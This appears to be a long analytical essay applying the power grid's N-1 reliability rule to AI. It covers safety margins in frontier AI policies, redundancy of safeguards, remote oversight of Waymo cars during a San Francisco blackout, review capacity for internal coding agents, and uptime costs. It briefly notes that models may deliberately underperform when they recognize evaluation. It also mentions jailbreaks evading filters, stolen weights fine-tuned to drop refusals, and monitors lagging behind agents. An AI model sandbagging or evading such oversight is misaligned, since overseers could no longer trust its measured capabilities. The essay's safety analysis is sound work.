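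Reinertsen anticipates this objection and replies that the sharp transition does more than restate the formula, because U and K interact and many combinations of them produce the same ratio. Many combinations do produce the same ratio, but this makes it a worse guide. With U at 0.1 and K at 0.9, the ratio is 1.00, as in the third row of the table, yet accuracy is 75% and the system does not collapse. Anyone who knows U and K can calculate the accuracy directly.

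In another experiment, U and K rose steadily over 150 steps, and an automatic controller added capacity whenever the ratio fell below 1.20. Over 300 runs per condition, the collapse rate was 79.4% without the controller and 58.7% with it. This is a drop of 20.7 percentage points, or 26.1% in relative terms, which the paper incorrectly reports as 26.1 percentage points. The controller could not raise C above 1.80. By step 120, holding the ratio at 1.20 required that maximum, so the target was out of reach for the last 30 steps.

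The accuracy formula doesn't include C. If it had determined the collapses here, adding capacity would have changed nothing, so the experiment must have used another rule that the paper doesn't state. The curve from the first experiment is a likely candidate. At 1.139, the average ratio with the controller on, it predicts a collapse rate of 58.6%, almost exactly the reported figure. If that was the rule, the controller reduced collapses by definition, because it raised the ratio and the simulation was built to produce fewer collapses at higher ratios.

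Reinertsen did not measure any deployed model and calls finding a way to estimate C, U and K in real systems the paper's most pressing open problem. A proper test must estimate all three before the model does its work, without using its accuracy on that work, and then check whether a low ratio predicted mistakes that ordinary accuracy tests had missed.

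## Safety margins in rules for dangerous capabilities

A company that wants reliable work from a model needs to know where the model becomes too weak for the job. Regulators and safety researchers also worry about the opposite limit, where a model becomes capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon. Several AI companies and the European Union have rules for how developers should act before a model reaches such a level. Many of these rules call for a buffer or a safety margin, so they depend on the N-1 rule's fifth premise, that someone can measure the limit.

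### An alarm below the threshold

A capability threshold describes something a model could do that would call for stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.

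Developers use evaluations to estimate whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because nobody can test this directly by having volunteers build one. These evaluations include exam questions, simulated tasks, and studies of how much a model helps novices with harmless lab work. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of 12 companies' policies, found that most of them compare evaluation results with thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

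A developer that waits for a model to reach the threshold may have no time to prepare, so it needs an alarm at a lower level. Suppose a test has a scale on which 100 marks the dangerous level. A sensible place for the alarm would be

alert level = T − (e + g × t + m)

where T is the threshold, e is the number of points that better prompts and tools could add to the testers' result, g is the expected rise in capability per month, t is the number of months until the next assessment, and m is an allowance for measurement error. If e is 8, g is 2, t is 6 and m is 10, the alarm belongs at 70. If progress then doubles to 4 points a month, the developer has to lower the alarm to 58 or test every three months instead of every six.

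These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to find. But the formula shows that all 30 points are a safety margin rather than headroom.

### Safety factors before AI

*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) describes how engineers keep this kind of reserve. A safety factor is the largest load a structure can bear without failing, divided by the load its designers planned for. A safety margin is the difference between the two. If a cable can hold 30 tonnes and its designers planned for 20, it has a safety factor of 1.5 and a safety margin of 10 tonnes.

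To carry the idea over to machine learning, Varshney and Alemzadeh use expected harm in place of load. Developers rarely know exactly how real use will differ from the training data. For each possible difference θ, let R(h, θ) be the expected harm from a model h, and R*(θ) the harm from the best model anyone could have chosen if they had known θ. The developer then chooses the model that minimizes

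max over θ of R(h, θ) / R*(θ)

or the same expression with a difference in place of the ratio. For example, model A might cause 2 units of harm in ordinary use and 12 under attack, while B causes 3 and 6. If the best possible figures are 2 and 5, A's worst ratio is 2.4 and B's is 1.5, so B is the safer choice.

This ratio is useful for comparing models, but because it is relative to the best available model, it doesn't measure how close a model is to causing a disaster. If even the best model would cause unacceptable harm under attack, a ratio of 1.5 is no reason to release B. Someone also has to list the possible values of θ and estimate the harm for each.

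In older fields, engineers can often look up an acceptable limit in a technical standard. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, a catalog of safety measures for people who write general-purpose AI standards, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) warn that this is not yet possible for general-purpose AI. They consider deciding what risk is acceptable arguably the hardest step, because it takes moral as well as technical judgment. A safety margin for a new model therefore has no agreed value comparable to the factor of 1.5 used for aircraft structures.

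### What the EU Code requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explicitly requires companies that sign it to use a safety margin. For each systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, a signatory normally defines measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. The signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin." Under Measure 4.1, the margin must be appropriate for the risk and take into account "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties."

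- "systemic risk sources," for example "capability improvements after the time of assessment"
- "systemic risk assessments," for example "under-elicitation of model evaluations" or the "historical accuracy of similar assessments"
- "the effectiveness of safety and security mitigations," for example "mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted."

Under-elicitation means testers failed to draw out everything the model can do. The first two items match the terms in the alert formula. The last item concerns the loss of a safeguard and is closest to the N-1 rule, but a company can account for a loss without being able to withstand it.

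Measure 4.1 doesn't specify a size or unit for the safety margin. Before selling a model, a signatory must describe to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, its margins and the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its case for accepting the risk. The signatory must also act if it can foresee that the risk will soon be unacceptable, for instance by adding safeguards or restricting access.

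Signing the Code is voluntary. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Code offers one way to show that they do. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says providers may use other suitable methods. Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance. The obligations took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers, which include recalling models, were due to begin a year later. The AI Office can therefore question whether a margin is appropriate, but the law sets no number to check it against.

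### The buffer Anthropic dropped

Anthropic once set a numerical margin. The first version of its policy, from September 2023, included a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which combines the amount of computation used in training with improvements in algorithmic efficiency. Three times the computation and three times the efficiency make nine times the effective compute.

This unit is useful because a company can estimate it before training a model. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, a sixfold buffer would last about ten months. Anthropic also had to test again after each fourfold increase, which would take a little under eight months at that rate. A model that started a factor of six below the threshold would therefore still be a factor of 1.5 below it at the next test.

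But the calculation depends on knowing how much more dangerous a model becomes with six times the effective compute. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's capabilities. It explained that specific methods can go out of date, and that evaluation science was not "mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer." It kept the fourfold trigger for testing but extended the alternative time limit from three months of improvements to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test more often but less well.

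The replacement was a qualitative margin. A May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to keep its existing safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

This was also hard to judge. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a physical laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. In unclear cases the company adopted the stronger safeguards, which is how a safety margin should work.

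The rewrite also separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, because the company believed that if it paused alone, less careful developers could end up in the lead. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research organization GovAI, concluded that being honest about such constraints is better on balance than keeping commitments a company would not follow. Version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2, 2026, contains capability thresholds and requires a risk report every three to six months, but it sets no numerical buffer.

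Anthropic can still act before a model crosses a threshold. Its policy counts one threshold, AI doubling the pace of AI progress, as met if the company either observes the doubling or expects it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing on November 10, 2026, that it had met this threshold. The company based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." A forecast replaced the old buffer here, and outsiders cannot check it as they could check a multiple of compute.

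### Google DeepMind's movable alarm

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the first version of its framework, from May 2024, the company said it would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as more precise testing, if a model triggered an evaluation threshold before the right safeguards were ready.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" below each critical level. The company chooses them to show when a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The thresholds can draw on expert opinion as well as test scores. If progress speeds up and the "safety buffer" becomes too small, Google DeepMind may test more often or move the thresholds, the same two choices as in the alert formula. Version 3.1 also added Tracked Capability Levels, which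 cover less extreme risks at lower levels of capability.

When a model sets off the alarm, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response, usually more safeguards. But if they judge that the model is still far away and the risk acceptable, they may instead set the alarm closer to the critical level. This makes sense if the old test was too easy, but it also lets a company reduce its margin just after a model has used it up. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomed the new levels but noted that the framework still relies on internal judgment "with limited external accountability." The 2003 blackout showed the danger of relying on internal judgment on the grid, where FirstEnergy used a higher rating for its Sammis-Star line than its neighbors did.

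OpenAI's approach has two stages, according to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025), a comparison of company frameworks. It uses automated proxy tests that it can run at scale, along with "deep dives" such as expert consultation and red-teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave. The automated tests can give early warning because a company can repeat them often during development. They provide a safety margin only if the score that triggers a deep dive is far enough below the dangerous level to allow for what the tests miss.

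### Whether the margin is large enough

An engineer can measure a cable's safety margin in tonnes, but dangerous capability has no common unit. A biology exam produces a percentage and a cyberattack exercise produces a count of completed steps, but neither converts directly into the number of people who could carry out an attack. Training compute is easy to count, but its relation to danger changes as algorithms improve. This affects the AI Act, which presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. In a statement included in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned that hundreds of models could pass this threshold within a few years. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers.

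Measurement error can also be as large as the margin. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's task horizon at about 12 hours, with an upper bound of 66 hours, 5.5 times the estimate. If a rule required a sixfold margin in task length, this uncertainty alone could use up nearly all of it, leaving almost nothing to cover better tools or the next model.

Some of the error may also be in the unsafe direction. A model may notice that it is being evaluated and perform worse on purpose, which a power line can't do during a load test. The limitations listed in Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* (2026) include the possibilities that models have stronger hidden capabilities or recognize tests more often than the company believes, and that relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale. An alarm that assumes steady growth between assessments would miss a sudden jump.

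A model can become more capable after its developer stops training it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers discover an AI system's capabilities after training instead of specifying them in advance. New prompts, fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples), or scaffolding (software that gives the model tools and lets it work in many steps) can then change what the system does. In the earlier example, a model that scored 68 would not set off an alarm at 70. If someone later built a tool that added 35 points, the model would score 103 with the same weights.

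Google DeepMind tries to anticipate this by testing models with scaffolding and extra computation. The EU Code also requires signatories to monitor models after release and to give outside evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards. These measures can reveal that a margin is gone, but the remedy depends on how the company released the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can restrict access the same day, but no company can take back weights that people have already downloaded.

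### An N-1 rule for safeguards

The rules so far set safety margins. An N-1 rule would instead require the system to remain acceptably safe after losing any one safeguard, including the most effective.

Suppose a company decides that at most 0.5% of dangerous requests may succeed. A filter blocks 99% of them, and a monitor stops 90% of those that get past the filter. If the two work independently, 0.1% succeed, which gives a safety factor of 5. But without the filter, 10% succeed, which is 20 times the limit, so the system fails the N-1 test despite its safety margin.

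If qᵢ is the share of dangerous requests that safeguard i lets through, and A is the acceptable share, the N-1 condition for independent safeguards is

the product of qᵢ over every safeguard except k ≤ A, for every k

The next table applies it to three designs. The last one includes a common cause of failure, a disguise that gets 0.3% of dangerous requests past every safeguard.

| Safeguards | Requests that succeed | After the worst single loss | Meets the 0.5% limit after a loss? |
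|---|---|---|---|
| One that blocks 99%, one that blocks 90% | 0.1% | 10% | No |
| Three that each block 95% | 0.01% | 0.25% | Yes |
| The same three, with a shared weakness | 0.31% | 0.55% | No |

Three moderate safeguards can therefore be better than an excellent one with a weak backup. Counting safeguards is not enough, however, because some cannot replace another that fails. Anthropic's protections against biological misuse include filters, access controls, red-teaming, rewards for reporting weaknesses, and research on attackers. Several of these find faults in the filters but cannot stop a dangerous request themselves.

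The company would also need a list of credible contingencies. A filter may crash, an engineer may turn it off by mistake, or an attacker may find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around it. Crashes are the easiest to handle. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a strategy called "safe fail," in which a system remains safe when it stops doing its job, like a train that brakes when the driver lets go of a handle. A provider can make the model stop answering whenever the filter stops responding. Users lose the service for a while, but no unfiltered answers get out. This safeguard doesn't stop a jailbreak, because the filter still appears to be working.

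Theft of the model's weights is the hardest contingency because a thief can run the model without the provider's filters, access controls or monitors. The stolen model may still refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning can remove that safeguard too. One event could therefore disable every safeguard, much like the loss of a whole substation. To meet an N-1 rule here, a company would need enough security controls that the failure of any one would not let a thief reach the weights.

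None of the three main documents requires an N-1 test of safeguards. The EU Code's margin must allow for mitigations that fail, and companies' safeguards must be robust against attack, but Measure 4.1 does not require companies to remove each safeguard in turn and reassess the risk. Google DeepMind's acceptance rules assess whether the safeguards together have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Anthropic's policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that attackers cannot reliably get around their protections. For the most advanced systems, it adds that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access should not gain significant help in causing a catastrophe. This comes close to an N-1 rule for people, since no single employee, including the chief executive, should be able to defeat the controls. But it is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does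 not commit to meeting it unilaterally.

Safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, could include such a test. Lee and colleagues mention defense in depth, or several layers of protection, as a common form of argument. Their own four patterns cover newly discovered capabilities, comparisons with existing systems, frequent updates, and risk thresholds. A company could add a pattern for lost safeguards without inventing a new method, because the test repeats the same risk assessment with one safeguard missing.

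Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains something similar, applied to claims instead of safeguards. The first claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely." (Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.) The second is that, if such misalignment exists anyway, catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated." If "very unlikely" meant 2% and "somewhat likely" meant 60%, the chance of catastrophe by this route would be at most 0.8%. If the first claim were wrong, the chance could be as high as 40%. A safety margin might allow for that by adding a little to the 0.8%, but an N-1 rule would require the 40% to be acceptable.

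## Spare capacity for people and monitors who check AI

An N-1 test of safeguards covers the loss of one. But a safeguard that depends on people can also fail when too many cases arrive at once, even if everyone is at work. The N-1 rule's sixth premise is that demand does not jump as capacity falls. Retries can break this premise for serving capacity. A single event can break it for oversight capacity by making many AI systems need help at the same time, even if nobody resends a request and no component has failed.

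### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune (2025) reported. Many traffic lights went dark, and Waymo driverless taxis began to stop in traffic.

When a Waymo car needs help deciding what to do, it sends a request to remote staff, who reply with advice that the car can accept or reject. The staff do not steer the cars or watch them continuously. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. One person for every 43 cars is enough only if few cars need help at the same time. Waymo and six other companies refused to disclose how often their cars request help, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

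Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks out of caution in its early days, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). They had worked in smaller power cuts, but during a larger one they led to "a concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog.

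Waymo (2026) gave the fullest timeline in its answers to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its state regulators. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the area without power. Some traffic lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and responses slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

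The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The 1,593 includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. It is a count of stops, although KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) treats it as a count of cars.

Hundreds of cars met the same unusual condition on the same evening and needed answers from the same group of people. Waymo did not attribute the delays to missing staff or broken cars.

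A second group of staff was overloaded. Waymo runs a hotline for police, firefighters and ambulance crews, and San Francisco's emergency dispatchers called it 31 times between roughly 3 and 8 p.m. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a crew on its way to a fire. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the source of these details, counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six the Saturday before. The city acknowledges that its records cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

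The overload also made itself worse, because stalled cars led to calls to the hotline and some of the cars blocked other robotaxis. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first. Staff who answer each car's question separately may not know which cars those are.

### Fifty staff and a threefold surge

A simpler, invented example shows why an N-1 reserve does not help much here. A company has 1,400 cars, and each sends a question every two hours on average, for a total of 700 an hour. Its 50 remote staff can each answer 20 an hour, or 1,000 in total, so the company has 30% of its oversight capacity in reserve. On paper, 15 staff could be absent and the other 35 could still answer every question. The N-1 rule alone would require only 36 staff.

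Now a power cut triples the number of questions to 2,100 an hour. All 50 staff are at work, but the backlog grows by 1,100 an hour. After one hour, a car that sends a new question waits 66 minutes for its turn. If the power returns after two hours and demand drops straight back to 700 an hour, there are 2,200 questions in the queue. The staff can clear only 300 more questions an hour than arrive, so the queue lasts another seven hours and 20 minutes.

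### Why waits grow before everyone is busy

Even without a surge, the reserve is smaller than it looks. Questions arrive at irregular intervals, and some take longer than others. Staff cannot save idle time for later, so when several questions arrive together, they create a backlog that carries over. With less spare time, each backlog lasts longer, and the next burst is more likely to arrive before it clears.

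For one person answering questions in order, a standard queueing formula gives

average wait = S × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where S is the average time to answer a question and ρ is the share of the time the person is busy. The formula assumes that questions arrive at random and that the time to answer them varies widely. As ρ approaches 1, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the wait grows without limit.

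When n people share one queue, the formula becomes

average wait = C × S / (n(1 − ρ))

where C is the chance that all n are busy when a question arrives. With S at three minutes, the results are:

| Share of time busy | Average wait, one person | Average wait, 50 people sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7 minutes | 0.1 seconds |
| 90% | 27 minutes | 13 seconds |
| 95% | 57 minutes | 45 seconds |
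| 99% | About 5 hours | 5.5 minutes |

A large team copes much better because somebody is usually about to become free. This also means that waits stay short until the team is near its limit. With 12 of the 50 staff absent, the average wait is about half a minute. With 14 absent it is almost two and a half minutes, and with 15 absent the remaining 35 have no spare time, so the queue tends to keep growing. In practice the reserve covers 12 or 13 absences. A manager can see the limit coming by tracking how busy the staff are instead of how long the cars wait.

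The formula describes a normal day, when the cars' questions are independent of each other. In a power cut, the questions have a common cause and arrive together, so the backlog calculation is a better guide.

### Planning for the surge instead of the absence

To plan for a surge, the company needs to know how many questions might arrive, how long the surge could last, and how long a car can safely wait. If the queue starts empty and the staff answer questions in order, the number of people needed is at least

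(D / r) × T / (T + W)

where D is the number of questions per hour during the surge, r is the number one person can answer per hour, T is the length of the surge in hours, and W is the longest acceptable wait. For a two-hour surge of 2,100 questions an hour:

| Longest acceptable wait | Staff needed |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 104 |
| 1 hour | 70 |
| 2 hours 12 minutes | 50 |

The existing 50 people would therefore be enough if the AI were drafting insurance letters that could wait until the evening. But a car at an intersection needs an answer in a minute or two. That would take more than twice as many people, and on a normal day they would be busy only about a third of the time.

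The surge also grows with the fleet. If the company doubled its fleet to 2,800 cars, the same power cut would produce 4,200 questions an hour, while one absent employee would still reduce capacity by only 20 questions an hour. An N-1 reserve of fixed size would therefore cover a smaller share of the surge as the fleet grew. San Francisco asked the state to make emergency planning requirements "scale proportionally with fleet size and service footprint" for much the same reason.

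A company could keep extra staff on call, but they would have to start work within the acceptable wait. At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo manager said the company could increase remote assistance to match demand. KQED reported that another manager said the company had improved its staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people it had added. Someone who needs half an hour to log in would be useful in a long power cut, but too late to help the first cars that stopped.

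### Asking fewer questions

Much of Waymo's response was to reduce demand. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer questions about dark traffic lights. An internal alert warns staff when such questions suddenly increase. At the March hearing, the company described a system for prioritizing operational problems, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA.

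In the invented example, the power cut adds 1,400 questions an hour. If a blackout setting removed 90% of them, demand would rise only to 840 an hour, and the existing 50 staff would be busy 84% of the time. The setting would be much cheaper than hiring 54 more people.

But when the company removes a question, it also removes a check. That may be reasonable at dark traffic lights, since Waymo counted more than 7,000 that its cars crossed successfully that Saturday, but it would be riskier in a situation the cars handled badly. The setting also works only for power cuts, so it may do nothing about a holiday crowd. Waymo cars were part of another traffic jam during the city's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, after which Mayor Daniel Lurie asked for statewide standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher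 robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

### Slowing the AI when reviewers fall behind

The other way to reduce demand is to run less AI. If each active system sends q questions an hour, the number of systems that n people can support is

ρ* × n × r / q

where ρ* is the highest share of time the staff should be busy. In the example, a limit of 90% lets the 50 staff answer 900 questions an hour. During the power cut each car sends 1.5 an hour, so the company should keep no more than 600 of its 1,400 cars on the road. This is load shedding, with cars in place of electricity customers.

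It has to start early. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests surged. In the example, the same delay would leave a backlog of about 1,000 questions, which would take another hour to clear even if no more arrived. San Francisco received the most incident reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Waymo has not published the size of its backlog, so it is unclear how much of the lag between the suspension and this peak came from the queue.

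Stopping is also less safe for a car than for most software. An AI agent that writes code can pause partway through a file without doing harm, but a car that stops in an intersection blocks traffic. Waymo's crews or tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars, and by the company's count first responders moved at least two more. The city's records show at least four incidents in which first responders moved driverless cars. The limit on activity therefore needs to take effect while the cars can still park themselves.

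Waymo reduced its Bay Area fleet before a storm on November 18, 2026, and paused the service at around 11 a.m. (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, 2026). One car still blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down elsewhere. Staffing may have had nothing to do with the decision, but the smaller fleet meant that fewer cars could need help at once.

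California now regulates some of these waits. Under rules described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message. The emergency provisions took effect on July 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The outage did not prompt the regulations, since the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) dates the first round of public comment to April 2025, before the outage.

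A 30-second limit indirectly requires a reserve, because a company can meet it in an emergency only with enough staff or few enough calls. The rules also let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size when public safety requires it, so the state could tie the number of cars to the number of people available to help them. After the outage, Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that regulators need to oversee how robotaxi companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

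### Reviewing agents inside an AI company

AI companies face a similar problem with agents that write their software. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied hazard-analysis methods from other safety-critical industries to a generic company whose coding agent can change its internal systems. Three of the requirements they derived concern oversight capacity:

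- People and monitors must be able to detect and stop any safety-relevant action faster than the AI can carry it out.
- If they can't, the company must "throttle the AI system's execution rate or buffer its outputs" until they catch up.
- If a model becomes more capable or autonomous than its safeguards allow for, the company must strengthen them or restrict the model to what they can cover.

The first requirement is hard to meet. Carlucci and colleagues cite a delay of about 30 minutes before OpenAI reviews its internal coding agents' interactions. An agent that acted every ten seconds would take another 180 actions in that time. Monitoring with this delay can find damage and help engineers undo it, but it can prevent damage only if the company holds back important actions, such as adding code to a shared system, until someone has checked them.

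Holding work back helps during a short surge, since reviewers can catch up afterward, but it doesn't help with permanent growth. If 50 reviewers can check 1,000 changes an hour and the agents' hourly output grows from 700 by 10% a month, output exceeds the reviewers' capacity within four months. The queue then grows until the company hires more reviewers or slows the agents. Because the change is gradual, no single event sets off an alarm. Carlucci and colleagues describe how a company might drift into this position as the volume of code grows while its review rules and reviewers' time stay fixed. They recommend tracking the amount of agent-written code relative to reviewers' capacity.

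Automated monitors can check far more than people can, but they often pass difficult cases on to people. The paper cites an arrangement at Anthropic in which people review roughly 30 summaries a week. Suppose a monitor checks a million actions a day and wrongly flags 0.01% of them, producing 100 false alarms for people to review. If a new model behaves differently and the rate rises to 0.1%, people would have 1,000 to review each day. More computing power for the monitor would not reduce that number. Carlucci and colleagues warn that replacing a model can leave monitors miscalibrated overnight in this way.

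Somebody also needs the authority to slow the agents down. In the public documents, Carlucci and colleagues found a named role that can authorize temporary use of a model before a full audit, but no named role that can pause or restrict it. They caution that companies may have assigned this power internally. Because they used only public documents, their analysis identifies what could go wrong but doesn't measure how often it does.

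### Hurried answers

Reviewers who fall behind may also work faster, so no queue appears. To answer 2,100 questions an hour, the 50 staff would have to average 86 seconds on each instead of three minutes. If this raised their error rate from 1% to 3%, the number of wrong answers would rise from seven an hour on a normal day to 63 an hour during the power cut.

Waymo's account of the December outage covers delays but not the accuracy of its staff's answers. In another incident, a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote employee, according to a federal investigation cited by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo says its cars can reject such advice. The senator's report does not link the mistake to overload, so it does not show whether pressure makes wrong answers more common.

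Extra time may not help reviewers catch every mistake either. Carlucci and colleagues argue that a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation along with its code tends to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently, even without time pressure. If they are right, a company with plenty of reviewers could still miss errors in code that the agent explains well.

A company can measure how workload affects its own staff's accuracy by mixing questions with known answers into their work and comparing error rates in quiet and busy periods. If the normal error rate is 1%, about 240 such questions during busy periods would give it an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It could then cap AI activity at the point where accuracy starts to fall, which may come well before the queue starts to grow.

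## What the reserve costs and what can replace it

The 104 staff who could handle the two-hour power cut would be busy only about a third of the time on a normal day. Spare servers may also not be needed for most of the year. The N-1 rule's seventh premise is that such a reserve is worth its cost. AI companies have more freedom than grid operators to decide that it isn't.

### Who requires headroom and who pays for it

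A transmission operator in the United States can't opt out of the N-1 rule and can be fined for breaking NERC's standards. Regulators let utilities recover the reasonable cost of lines and reserves through customers' rates. A customer who would prefer cheaper power and a few more blackouts has to pay anyway, because everyone shares the same network.

AI providers set most of their own reliability targets. A contract with a business customer may promise a certain uptime (the share of time that the service works). If the provider misses it, the customer usually gets a partial refund, which may be much smaller than the customer's loss. The provider pays for its own spare servers and can raise prices only as far as competition allows.

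Anthropic and OpenAI publish their uptime, usually for the previous 90 days. The table uses their published figures for June (Anthropic, 2026), August (Anthropic, 2026), March (OpenAI, 2026) and November (OpenAI). The April figure comes from Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) and the September figures from Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, both of which drew on the companies' reports.

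| Published in 2026 | Claude API | claude.ai | OpenAI APIs | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | – | – | 99.99% | 99.91% |
| Late April | 99.05% | – | – | – |
| June 10 | 99.17% | 98.82% | – | – |
| August 26 | 99.46% | 99.36% | – | – |
| Early September | 99.5% | 99.4% | 99.94% | 99.64% |
| Late November | – | – | 99.97% | 99.26% |

Over 90 days, each tenth of a percentage point of uptime is a little more than two hours. The Claude API's disruption therefore fell from about 20 hours in the April figure, which Uptime Institute called substandard for business use, to about 11 hours in September.

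ChatGPT's decline is harder to interpret because OpenAI seems to count ChatGPT as impaired when any part of it is. Its 99.26% availability is lower than that of any of its 16 components, and the components' separate losses add up to almost the same loss as ChatGPT's. Ordinary conversations were available 99.95% of the time, which would be about one hour of trouble in 90 days instead of 16 hours. The agent feature, at 99.55%, accounts for more than half of ChatGPT's lost availability.

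User complaints also suggest that early 2026 was a bad period. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that Ookla, which measures internet performance, counted the days when an AI app drew more than ten times its own median number of complaints. Four major apps had 51 such days in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier, and Claude accounted for 39 of them. Claude had almost no complaints in early 2025, so its median may be low and easy to exceed.

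None of these figures shows how much downtime would have been avoided with more headroom, because an hour lost to a faulty configuration change counts the same as an hour lost to a shortage of replicas.

### Spare servers during a shortage

In April 2026 Anthropic said that demand had stretched its infrastructure, "particularly at peak hours" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). The company had already capped usage at those hours. Some users suspected it had also lowered quality to save computing power, but Anthropic has said it does not degrade its models on purpose.

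The shortage continued into the autumn. In October, *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When demand exceeds its long-term capacity, the company buys short-term capacity at a higher price. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) put the bill at $5.0 billion in one quarter, based on the company's stock-market filing.

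A shortage makes headroom more expensive, because idle servers could be earning money from customers the provider is turning away. Providers are therefore most tempted to use up the reserve when demand is close to the limit.

By the end of November, the market for rented chips had loosened. Parekh (2026) reported in the newsletter article *AI* that Anthropic had returned some chips and that SpaceX had cut the rent on Nvidia's Blackwell chips by almost 30%. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who say some startups are quietly trying to pass capacity on to others.

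Customers were still running into limits that month. The analyst Nick Patience cites a November survey by the research company Futurum, in which 62% of companies using Claude said limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. The question covered plan allowances as well as capacity caps, so some of these companies may have used up what they had paid for.

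### When a spare region pays for itself

A reserve is worth buying if

C < n × s × h × V

where C is its annual cost, n is the number of failures a year that would otherwise cause an outage, s is the share of those failures it can absorb, h is the length of each outage in hours, and V is the loss per hour.

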